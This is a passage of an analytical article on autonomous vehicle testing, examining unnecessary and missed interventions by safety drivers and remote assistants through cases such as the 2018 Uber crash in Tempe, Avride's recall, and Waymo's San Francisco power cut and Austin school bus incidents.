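Koopman objects to rewarding low disengagement counts, but he accepts that disengagements may be useful to engineers. A cluster of unnecessary takeovers at one junction may show that the vehicle approaches it in a way that alarms people. It may also alarm other road users, causing them to brake or swerve.

The number of unnecessary takeovers also helps to show drivers' threshold for taking over. If the number drops sharply while the software, the routes and the drivers' opinion of the system stay the same, the drivers have probably begun to wait longer. The company should then check its recordings for missed interventions before treating the drop as an improvement. It can't notice the drop if it has discarded every takeover that it classed as unnecessary after a simulation.

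Learning from takeover records depends on drivers being honest about why they took over. If a company punishes drivers for unnecessary takeovers, they have a reason to invent better explanations and to hold back from taking over. It seems best to use the records to improve the vehicle and the training, and not to set drivers' pay or rank companies.

### Which remedies avoid adding missed interventions

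Telling drivers to be less cautious is the simplest way to reduce unnecessary takeovers, but it is also the worst, because it raises their threshold for taking over without helping them recognize which moments are dangerous.

Showing drivers what the vehicle has detected is more promising, because it could help them tell harmful moments from harmless ones. Suppose a display let the driver in the table recognise that 600 of the 1,000 moments with a 0.5% chance of harm were entirely safe. The driver could then take over only in the other 400, which would include all five harmful moments. That would remove 600 unnecessary takeovers and add no misses.

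*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested displays of this kind with 48 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car had Level 2 assistance and sometimes missed a hazard without warning the driver. One group saw no extra information. The others saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a line showing its planned path, or both. A driver could notice a failure because a pedestrian had no box, or because the planned path ran through them.

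The boxes improved people's awareness of the situation the most, and the planned path built the most trust. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays improved takeovers largely by raising that awareness. All six test events were failures that the driver needed to catch, so the results are encouraging for reducing missed interventions. They are much weaker evidence about unnecessary takeovers, which depend on what drivers do when the car is driving correctly.

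Displays could also lead drivers to trust the vehicle more than is safe. In Munich, the ADS lost track of objects that it had already detected, so the vehicle may not stop for a stopped car even if the display shows a box around it. A driver who relaxes on seeing the box will make fewer unnecessary takeovers but may react too late when the box disappears.

Another approach is to change how the vehicle drives. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of speed assistance that learned from drivers' interventions. In the study, 43 people drove the same simulated route several times. When a driver pressed a pedal, the software moved the start of the correction earlier, because people react late, and then averaged the driver's speed with its own, because people tend to overcorrect. Interventions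 became significantly less frequent, and satisfaction rose.

But no situation in that experiment required a takeover, so it can't show whether people who had grown comfortable with the car would have missed a necessary one. Another drawback of copying preferences is that an ADS would avoid some unnecessary takeovers by breaking the speed limit. The software adopts a driver's changes to the set speed without averaging them, and in the commuter study most such changes on straight roads took the car above the limit.

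Earlier, smoother braking seems a better habit to copy from human drivers. If Wang and Zhou are right that people react to late braking, a vehicle that slowed in good time would give them less reason to take over. It might also reduce missed interventions, because a failure to slow would be a clearer sign to the driver that something was wrong. None of these studies tested this or measured both unnecessary and missed interventions. A fair test would mix situations the vehicle can handle with ones it can't, without telling drivers which are which, and count the two kinds of mistake separately.

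## How people miss interventions that were needed

When someone fails to intervene, investigators have to estimate what an attentive person in the same seat could have done. They don't have to simulate what the ADS would have done without an intervention, because none occurred.

### Three tests for a miss

A failure to step in counts as a missed intervention only if it passes three tests.

1. Harm was coming. Without help, the vehicle was going to crash, break a traffic rule or cause whatever other harm is being considered.
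2. A prepared person could have seen it coming. "Prepared" here means trained, watching the road and ready to act, but without the benefit of hindsight.
3. Enough time remained to act once the danger was evident.

A safety driver who looks at a phone for 20 seconds on an empty road fails at the job but misses no intervention, because none was needed. If a child runs out from behind a parked van, even an attentive driver may be unable to see the danger in time to intervene.

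The third test needs some arithmetic. Suppose that a test vehicle is heading for a stopped car at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres a second, and the ADS doesn't brake. A safety driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 27 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 23 metres more. The driver therefore needs 50 metres, which the vehicle would cover in 2.8 seconds at its original speed, so the danger has to be evident at least 2.8 seconds ahead. For a reaction time r, a speed v and a deceleration a, the general rule is

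time needed = r + v / 2a

The table applies it to other speeds, with the same reaction time and braking.

| Speed | Distance covered while reacting | Braking distance | How far ahead the danger must be evident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 7 m | 1 m | 1.8 seconds |
| 25 mph | 17 m | 9 m | 2.3 seconds |
| 40 mph | 27 m | 23 m | 2.8 seconds |
| 65 mph | 44 m | 60 m | 3.6 seconds |

At low speeds, the driver spends nearly all of the time reacting, so driving slowly gives much less extra time than one might expect. The rule also assumes that the driver has to stop completely. Steering away or slowing down may take less time, and a driver who can't avoid a collision may still make it much less severe.

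### Why a crash with a safety driver aboard may not be a miss

Other people cause many crashes that a safety driver could do little about. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA figures on 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which the ADS had been engaged at some point in the preceding 30 seconds.

Light vehicles with a safety driver aboard and the ADS still engaged were in 30 sideswipes with vehicles going the same way. In 29 of these, the other vehicle struck the test vehicle. About a quarter of the 29 test vehicles were stationary, and about half were going straight ahead. The test vehicle was also the one struck in 18 of the 19 crashes that involved backing. Some of these safety drivers might have been able to sound the horn or move away, but it would be wrong to assume that they all could.

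Collisions with something in front of the vehicle are more likely to involve a missed intervention. Espeland counts 21 of these with a safety driver aboard and the ADS engaged. Fourteen involved stationary or other objects, four a pedestrian or an animal, and three a parked vehicle. The second test still matters, because about a third of the 21 involved debris on the road, which can be hard to see and is much easier to overlook than a parked vehicle.

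A driver may also have intervened without success. In one crash Espeland describes, a test vehicle had stopped in a car park because another vehicle was reversing towards it. The operator took over and reversed too, but the other driver kept coming and hit the front of the test vehicle. If the operator couldn't have moved away any sooner, the intervention was ineffective rather than missed.

### Why attentive people stop paying attention

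Safety drivers spend most of their time watching a system work properly. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed research on this kind of monitoring. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), discusses "automation complacency", which means that people monitor an automated system less well than they should, typically because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control rooms, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship.

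People become worse at noticing a system's failures as the system improves. Those failures can be rare. According to Waymo's simulations, safety drivers in Phoenix prevented 27 contacts over about 6.1 million miles, or one every 226,000 miles. At an average of 25 mph, a person who monitored a vehicle for 2,000 hours a year would prevent one such contact every four or five years. Waymo's drivers did catch these 27, so the task is possible, but almost nothing in an ordinary working day reminds a driver why monitoring matters.

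Fading vigilance and growing trust can both lead people to miss needed interventions, but they need different remedies. Vigilance fades when someone has watched for a long time with little to do, even if they think the vehicle is unreliable. Shorter shifts and more breaks should help. Trust grows over weeks or months as the vehicle repeatedly handles the same junctions correctly, and breaks won't do much to change that. A well-rested driver can still check less carefully than they did in their first week.

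Distraction is partly a result of both, since a phone is more tempting when the road seems to need no attention. But the job itself can also distract safety drivers, because some companies ask them to record unusual events on a screen, which means looking away from the road just after something unusual has happened.

A driver can also miss an intervention while looking straight at the danger. In the example at 40 mph, a driver who waits one second too long to see whether the vehicle will brake starts braking 5 metres from the stopped car and hits it at about 35 mph. A half-second delay leads to a collision at 25 mph. Drivers are especially tempted to wait if the vehicle has always braked before, or if the company discourages unnecessary takeovers.

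### What the takeover experiments measure

The 1.5-second reaction time is an assumption about a prepared person, and real takeover times vary widely. Wang and Zhou cite work by Eriksson and Stanton, who found that people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no emergency. They also cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and co-authors, which measured how takeover time depends on urgency, the time available, the form of the request and what else the driver was doing. The longest times are not evidence of how people respond to a pedestrian in the road, but with a range this wide, a single average can be very misleading.

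Favaro's *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* reports a 2019 experiment with 40 people in a driving simulator. The automation disengaged at different speeds and after different lengths of time. The researchers measured how quickly people steered, braked or accelerated, and how far the car drifted from the centre of its lane, including on an S-shaped bend that participants had driven manually for comparison. Speed significantly affected every measure, but the results did not justify an age limit for drivers. Favaro suggests that vehicles that rely on a human backup may need a lower speed limit than ordinary cars.

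That seems sensible, because stopping distance also increases with speed. But the participants were responding to automation that had disengaged. In the cases that matter most here, the ADS stays on and fails to respond to something, so the driver first has to notice that it hasn't responded. This experiment doesn't measure how long that takes.

Wang and Zhou studied whether drivers on real roads brake enough after they take over. They reviewed video and vehicle data by hand and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or followed another car, excluding takeovers for turns, lane changes and traffic lights. Most drivers braked enough, in that their hardest braking exceeded what the speed and gap required when the assistance switched off, assuming the car ahead kept its speed and the driver responded without delay.

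But they often had little room to spare. In the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the one ahead, the conflict took a median of 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter of the conflicts had not resolved after five seconds. A conflict counted as resolved when the car stopped closing or the time to collision returned to its earlier level. Wang and Zhou separately examined 749 safety-critical cases, of which 323 involved a rapid approach to a vehicle ahead. In 40% of these 323, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

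In 97 of the rapid approaches, the car ahead was visible on video but was absent, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. The recordings don't show which component was responsible, but a driver can't rely on the car to brake in cases like these.

The people in this study were using Level 2 driver assistance and had no special training as safety drivers. The data include only cases where someone took over, so they leave out everyone who should have taken over and didn't. Still, the margin in some takeovers was narrow enough that a slightly slower driver could have acted too late.

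### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The Tempe crash happened just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A modified Volvo SUV belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself at about 44 mph on a street with a 45 mph limit, with one operator aboard. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The timeline below combines the vehicle's data with video of the operator, both from the NTSB.

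| Seconds before impact | What the ADS did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected the pedestrian | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle, not in the SUV's path | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown, stationary object | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane | Kept looking down |
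| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still not in the SUV's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its path, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
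| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the steering wheel |

The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The ADS detected the pedestrian early enough, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

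Uber's handling of emergencies made the operator even more important. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the ADS suppressed braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. If after that second it still couldn't avoid a collision within its limits, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms and unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In effect, Uber reduced unnecessary interventions by the software by relying on the operator to act when intervention was needed, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

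#### Whether the operator could have prevented it

The first test for a miss is easy to apply, because the ADS didn't brake for the pedestrian and the harm happened.

The second depends on whether an attentive operator could have seen her. The investigators found that people could see considerably better at the site than the video from the SUV's forward-facing cameras suggests. She appears in that video only about 2 seconds before impact. At 44 mph, a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds would need about 2.9 seconds to stop at the braking rate used in the table, so anyone judging from the video alone could conclude that the operator could not have stopped in time.

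Four days after the crash, police repeated the approach at the same time of night. An officer of similar height to the pedestrian, in similar dark clothing, stood in the road with a bicycle while another officer drove the SUV towards her at 5 mph. The driver could see her when the SUV was 637 feet (194 metres) from the point of impact. An operator travelling at 44 mph would probably have noticed the pedestrian at a shorter distance, since the police driver was going slowly and knew what to look for. However, the NTSB found that the streetlights lit the pedestrian's path well enough and that nothing blocked the view of her from 5.6 seconds before impact.

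The investigators accepted that even a good driver might not have spotted her at once. The SUV was still on a bend when the ADS first detected her, and drivers on a bend don't usually scan the area outside their lanes. By the time the SUV reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact, she was entering the through lane next to the SUV's, where an attentive driver would normally look.

The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped before the point of impact by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the ADS's first detection. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

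These figures seem to understate the time the driver had left to start braking. The calculation appears to subtract the SUV's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact at constant speed, but a braking vehicle covers only about half the distance it would cover at constant speed. On the straight, the SUV was 74 metres away and needed about 22 metres to stop, so the driver had 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, before having to brake. The case therefore passes the third test fairly comfortably.

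#### Where the operator was looking

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the SUV was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes or so. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. That was a clear warning, although it didn't count as a missed intervention because nothing happened.

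She told investigators that she had been using the vehicle's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction then. The data did show that she had responded to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash. The show was already streaming when the ADS warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control within about 3 seconds. Her response to an explicit request is weak evidence of how well she would notice a failure that came with no warning.

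#### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber's rules prohibited phone use and required operators to keep their hands near the wheel and one foot over the brake pedal. Their three-week training included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies simulating jaywalking pedestrians. The operator in Tempe had driven the test route in autonomous mode 73 times and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

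But the company seldom checked whether operators followed the rules on the road. Supervisors could watch video from the cameras facing the operators, but usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and it probably missed others because it checked so rarely. It dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.

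Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more vehicles, and provided a tablet to make recording easier. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object if the operator watched a television show.

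Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

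#### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

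The investigators describe the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible, since she had driven the route many times and few people would watch television while steering a car themselves. But one person's behaviour can't show how much of the distraction came from trust in the vehicle and how much from a willingness to break the rules. Either way, regular video checks could have revealed the problem before the fatal crash.

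When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each vehicle and installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two, and stopped suppressing emergency braking. These changes address distraction and tiredness more directly than misplaced trust, because a driver can watch the road and still wait too long to intervene.

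### The Avride investigation and recall

A more recent American case shows that misses can be much harder to identify from crash reports. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which provides robotaxi rides in Dallas through Uber. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2026), cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. In every crash, the ADS was driving with an operator in the driver's seat.

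After reviewing video of each crash, the agency described vehicles that

- changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path;
- failed to slow or stop for slow or stationary vehicles ahead;
- failed to avoid vehicles entering their lane;
- hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane.

NHTSA said this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence" in the automated driving system. Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that one vehicle hit the door of a parked truck, causing a minor injury, and another merged into a van while avoiding a truck.

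Avride recalled its software on 223 vehicles in August because the automated driving system could veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane without yielding or leaving enough room. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride wrote that this could happen with little warning, whether or not the indicator was on, and leave the operator too little time to prevent a collision.

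A crash between two cars driving side by side could easily fail the third test even with a fully attentive operator, because there may be too little time to react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars are in neighbouring lanes, 1.7 metres apart, and one drifts towards the other at 1 metre a second. They touch after 1.7 seconds, so an operator who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 0.2 seconds left to steer back. If the car swerves at 1.5 metres a second, they touch before the operator has reacted.

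Avride's explanation doesn't cover the other kinds of crash, though. A stationary vehicle ahead is usually visible for longer, and at 10 mph an operator needs only 1.8 seconds, or about 8 metres, to stop, so crashes into stationary vehicles are more likely to be missed interventions. Crashes into objects that partly block the lane fall in between, because the operator may reasonably expect the vehicle to steer around them and may find it hard to judge whether it will leave enough room.

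Three software updates, released between January and March 2026, restricted sideways manoeuvres and prevented lane changes when the ADS identified a possible conflict. The last had reached every vehicle by 27 April, nine days before the investigation opened. In the summer, Avride began installing another update, which warns the operator of a possible collision from a sideways manoeuvre. The warning will help only if it comes early enough, and in the example of the drifting car it would have to sound almost as soon as the car began to move across.

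#### Sixteen crashes or 21 incidents

The two documents give different totals. NHTSA counts 16 crashes. It lists 18 report numbers, but three of these are versions of the same report, ending in 1, 2 and 3, so the list matches the total. Avride wrote in the recall report that NHTSA had cited 21 incidents when it opened the investigation, and that NHTSA's information request of 26 June had asked about the same 21.

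Neither document explains the other five incidents. The agency may have added incidents by the time it sent the request, and Avride may have applied the later total to the opening date, but that is a guess. For the opening of the investigation, 16 is the better figure because the individual reports support it. The figure of 21 is best attributed to Avride's recall report.

#### What silence in a crash report means

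Jones reports for KERA News that only one of the incident descriptions mentions a safety monitor trying to intervene. The Next Web went further, stating that the monitor had tried to intervene in only one of the 16 crashes. That doesn't follow, because a company can describe a crash without mentioning everything the monitor did.

An operator can also start to act before the record shows it. In the study by Wang and Zhou, drivers who took over by braking or steering began before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, but a crash during that gap would happen with the automation still on. If an operator's foot was still moving toward the brake, the vehicle's data might show no sign of it.

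Avride's reports may also be incomplete. NHTSA has opened a separate inquiry after finding that the company reported no injuries in some crashes where police had recorded them, according to *Government Questions Avride Crash Reports About Injuries*. That doesn't show that Avride left out attempts to intervene, but it is a good reason not to treat their absence from a report as evidence that there were none.

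An operator may have done nothing because another driver caused the crash or there was no time to react. According to The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers*, Avride said that most of the incidents had happened at low speed and that other road users had triggered many of them. It did not say whether its operators could have prevented them. A reported attempt to intervene can still be a miss. The operator in Tempe turned the wheel before the impact, but far too late to help.

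### Finding misses that didn't end in a crash

Most missed interventions probably end without a crash, because another driver brakes, a cyclist swerves or the road happens to be clear. The data shows no takeover at these moments, so companies have to search their recordings to find them.

One way to find missed interventions is to look for signs of danger during automated driving, such as a very short time to collision, the vehicle running a red light, or sudden braking by someone nearby. Reviewers can then set aside the moments when the driver took over and apply the three tests to the rest. Wang and Zhou used a similar starting point for another purpose. Of the 1,887 approaches they analysed, 308 ended in disengagement within the period they followed. Reviewing approaches like the other 1,579 could show which drivers were right not to take over and which were lucky.

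According to NHTSA's recall report, Avride reassessed the reported incidents before its recall, together with its disengagement data and near-miss records. It didn't publish how many near misses it found or whether its operators could have prevented them.

A search that depends on what the ADS recognised at the time will miss some of the worst cases. If the pedestrian in Tempe had been slightly further ahead and escaped, the log would have contained a series of vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects, and no emergency until the last moment, if at all. Companies can reduce this problem by running newer software on old recordings. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the ADS correctly identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and predicted that she would cross the SUV's path.

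Reviewers should also watch a random sample of ordinary driving to look for missed interventions that the search didn't find. Suppose that in 5,000 hours of driving, safety drivers made 105 necessary interventions and the search finds 35 missed ones. The drivers then seem to have made 75% of the interventions that were needed. Reviewers watch 100 random hours in which the search found nothing, and find one more miss. At that rate, there would be about 50 more in the whole 5,000 hours, and the drivers' share would fall to 55%. One extra miss is far too little for a precise estimate, but it would be a strong reason to watch more of the recordings.

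Video of the driver shows what they were doing when they should have intervened, which road recordings can't. If the driver was looking at a phone, the company has a problem with supervision or complacency. If the driver was watching the road with a foot above the brake, they may have trusted the vehicle too much, misunderstood what it was about to do or waited for it to respond. Reviewers can ask the driver soon afterwards why they didn't intervene, as long as the driver won't be fired for an honest answer.

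## When remote staff are asked needlessly, answer wrongly or are not asked

Unlike a safety driver, a remote assistant usually learns of a problem only when the automated driving system (ADS) sends a request, so nobody steps in if the ADS fails to detect that it needs help.

### Whose miss it is

Suppose a robotaxi comes to a street that a fallen power line has closed. If the ADS misclassifies the line as a shadow and drives on, the system is responsible for the miss because it never requested help, even though a remote assistant might have had plenty of time to give it. The assistant is responsible if the ADS stops and requests a check on whether the street is open, and the assistant wrongly answers that it is.

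| | The ADS requested help | The ADS did not request help |
|---|---|---|
| **The vehicle needed help** | Necessary intervention if the answer was right and came in time; otherwise a miss by the remote staff | Missed intervention by the system |
| **The vehicle did not need help** | Unnecessary intervention, or a harmful one if a wrong answer made things worse | Correct restraint |

A late answer isn't always the fault of the person who gave it, since the company decides how many people are on duty.

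The threshold rule for safety drivers also applies to an ADS's requests for help, with the downside of a needless request in place of the downside of a needless takeover. But the software has to estimate the chance of harm itself. If it wrongly estimates that chance as close to zero, it won't send a request, even if the company sets a very low threshold. Lowering the threshold mostly adds requests in situations where the software's estimate was already uncertain.

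### One request from start to finish

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes most of the steps below, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected delays from other companies.

1. The ADS meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. It sends a question or a proposed path, and stays in control of the vehicle.
2. The request travels to a remote centre, which takes a median of 150 to 250 milliseconds at Waymo and 300 at Motional.
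3. Software assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification. If nobody is free, the request waits.
4. The agent looks at the scene and answers.
5. The answer travels back, which takes 80 milliseconds at Motional.
6. The ADS compares the answer with its current surroundings, and follows it, delays or rejects it. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that put off a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.
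7. The vehicle drives on, and the agent returns to the pool to wait for another request.

For remote assistance, the wait for a free agent and the quality of the answer probably matter much more than transmission delay. Waymo gives no exact time for the whole exchange, but if it averaged a hypothetical 8 seconds, the two transmissions to and from the Philippines, at 250 milliseconds each, would account for only half a second. Moving every agent to the United States would save 0.2 seconds. The senator's office is concerned about transmission delays, which reach 333 milliseconds at worst at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility, and it cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research is a good reason to worry about remote driving, where a person steers using camera images.

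If a vehicle gets no answer from remote staff, it is supposed to stay safe on its own. Interiano writes that an Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

At Waymo, the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent answers. These cases are unusually easy to classify and need no simulation, because the recording shows what the vehicle did without help. If it drove on safely and legally, the request was needless. Requests that agents did answer can't be assumed to be needless, since they include the ones the ADS had not resolved.

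### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a company blog post, explains that its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and slow answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

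Considered individually, most of these requests were probably needless. Waymo describes the confirmations as a precaution from its early deployment, and it has since begun giving vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they cross more decisively. But the company hasn't published how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a request, or how often an agent told the vehicle to wait. Some of the confirmations may have been necessary, because police were directing traffic at some junctions, and a vehicle that applied the four-way-stop rule there might have driven against an officer's signals.

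An invented example shows how harmless requests can cause harm together. Suppose 20 agents are available and each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, so the agents can handle 40 requests a minute. If more arrive, the queue grows by the difference every minute, and a new request has to wait for the whole queue ahead of it:

wait in minutes = (requests per minute − 40) × minutes of overload ÷ 40

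| Requests per minute | Queue after 15 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | None |
| 44 | 60 | 1.5 minutes |
| 50 | 150 | 3.75 minutes |
| 60 | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 80 | 600 | 15 minutes |

At 60 requests a minute, a vehicle soon waits 7.5 minutes for 30 seconds of an agent's attention. If requests then fall to 10 a minute, the agents need another 10 minutes to clear the queue. Real requests arrive in bunches, so short queues would form even below 40 a minute.

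A needless request does very little harm when an agent is free, but in a long queue it delays every request behind it. If agents answer in order of arrival, a vehicle blocking a fire engine may wait so long that its necessary request becomes a missed intervention. A company can reduce this risk by answering urgent requests first or by having its vehicles send fewer requests. In the example, removing a third of the 60 requests a minute would prevent the queue.

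The backlog may not be the only cause, because some vehicles may have been unable to reach remote staff at all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's account doesn't mention this. Hiring more agents would shorten a queue but wouldn't help a vehicle that had lost its connection.

Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, also points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Someone may have to move one vehicle before another can go anywhere, which is hard to arrange if remote staff treat each vehicle separately. The street could stay blocked even if every agent answered correctly. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

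### School buses in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo vehicle approached from the opposite direction, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

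The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus, and the ADS sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus crashed.

If the harm in question is a traffic violation, the answer was wrong and the violation followed, but it is harder to say whether the answer caused it. A person seems to have overruled the vehicle's correct decision to stop, which would make this a harmful intervention. However, the vehicle might have driven on without any answer if Waymo had not fully fixed an earlier, similar fault. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that fault could make a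 vehicle slow or stop for a school bus and then keep going. Waymo updated the software on 17 November, eight weeks before the January case. Engineers could test whether the answer caused the violation by rerunning the software without the answer, and again with the answer "Yes".

Bus camera footage can't distinguish these two explanations, because the vehicle stops and then goes in both. Only the log of requests shows whether an agent was involved. By 23 January, when the NTSB opened its investigation, the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, according to Education Week (2026). The 12 January case isn't enough reason to attribute them all to remote staff, nor is the recall enough reason to attribute them all to software. If the ADS sent no request, the system was responsible for the missed intervention. The bus cameras were especially valuable for finding those cases,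 since there was no request to review.

#### Why the ADS followed a wrong answer

All seven companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does, at least for some kinds of advice. An ADS can check a suggested path fairly well because its sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. It is much harder for the ADS to check the answer to a question it sent to an agent because its own assessment was uncertain. Rejecting the "No" in Austin would have required the software to make the same judgement it had referred to the agent.

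Treating the two possible errors differently would help, because a wrong "No" could have killed a child, while a wrong "Yes" would have made the vehicle wait a little longer unnecessarily. If a wrong "No" is 1,000 times as bad, as assumed earlier, the agent should say "No" only when the chance of active signals is below about 0.1%, and the vehicle should stay stopped if the agent isn't sure. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time is understandable when other vehicles are waiting, but it could encourage quick answers to questions that need more careful checking.

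The senator's office also asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. A foreign licence seems unlikely to be the problem, because Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines and this one was in Michigan. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds wouldn't explain the agent's answer either, although the connection may have been unusually slow that morning.

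#### Where the investigations stand

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), overstates what the agency had reported. The agency had only described the sequence of events and had marked its account as subject to change. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in January 2027 at the earliest.

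Koopman also argues that the documented violations should already prompt discussion of when a company should stop operating. The school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were running, and Waymo declined. Koopman suggests Waymo could have put safety drivers in the vehicles instead. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a person at the wheel could have seen the stop arms directly and responded without waiting for the ADS to ask.

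The cases continued after January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB was looking into a vehicle that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA will also try to identify what caused the later incidents, which could show how many involved remote staff.

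Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it.

### Tesla's crashes under remote drivers

A remote driver can cause a collision more directly than an assistant can, because the ADS no longer controls the vehicle's path. The table lists the five Tesla crashes that Electrek had counted in the federal data by October 2026. The details come from UA.News, except the Houston speed, which comes from Electrek.

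| Date and place | What happened under remote control | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The operator accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The operator was helping with navigation and hit a construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car hit a tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | The operator was moving the car between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and hit the SUV | 0.4 mph |
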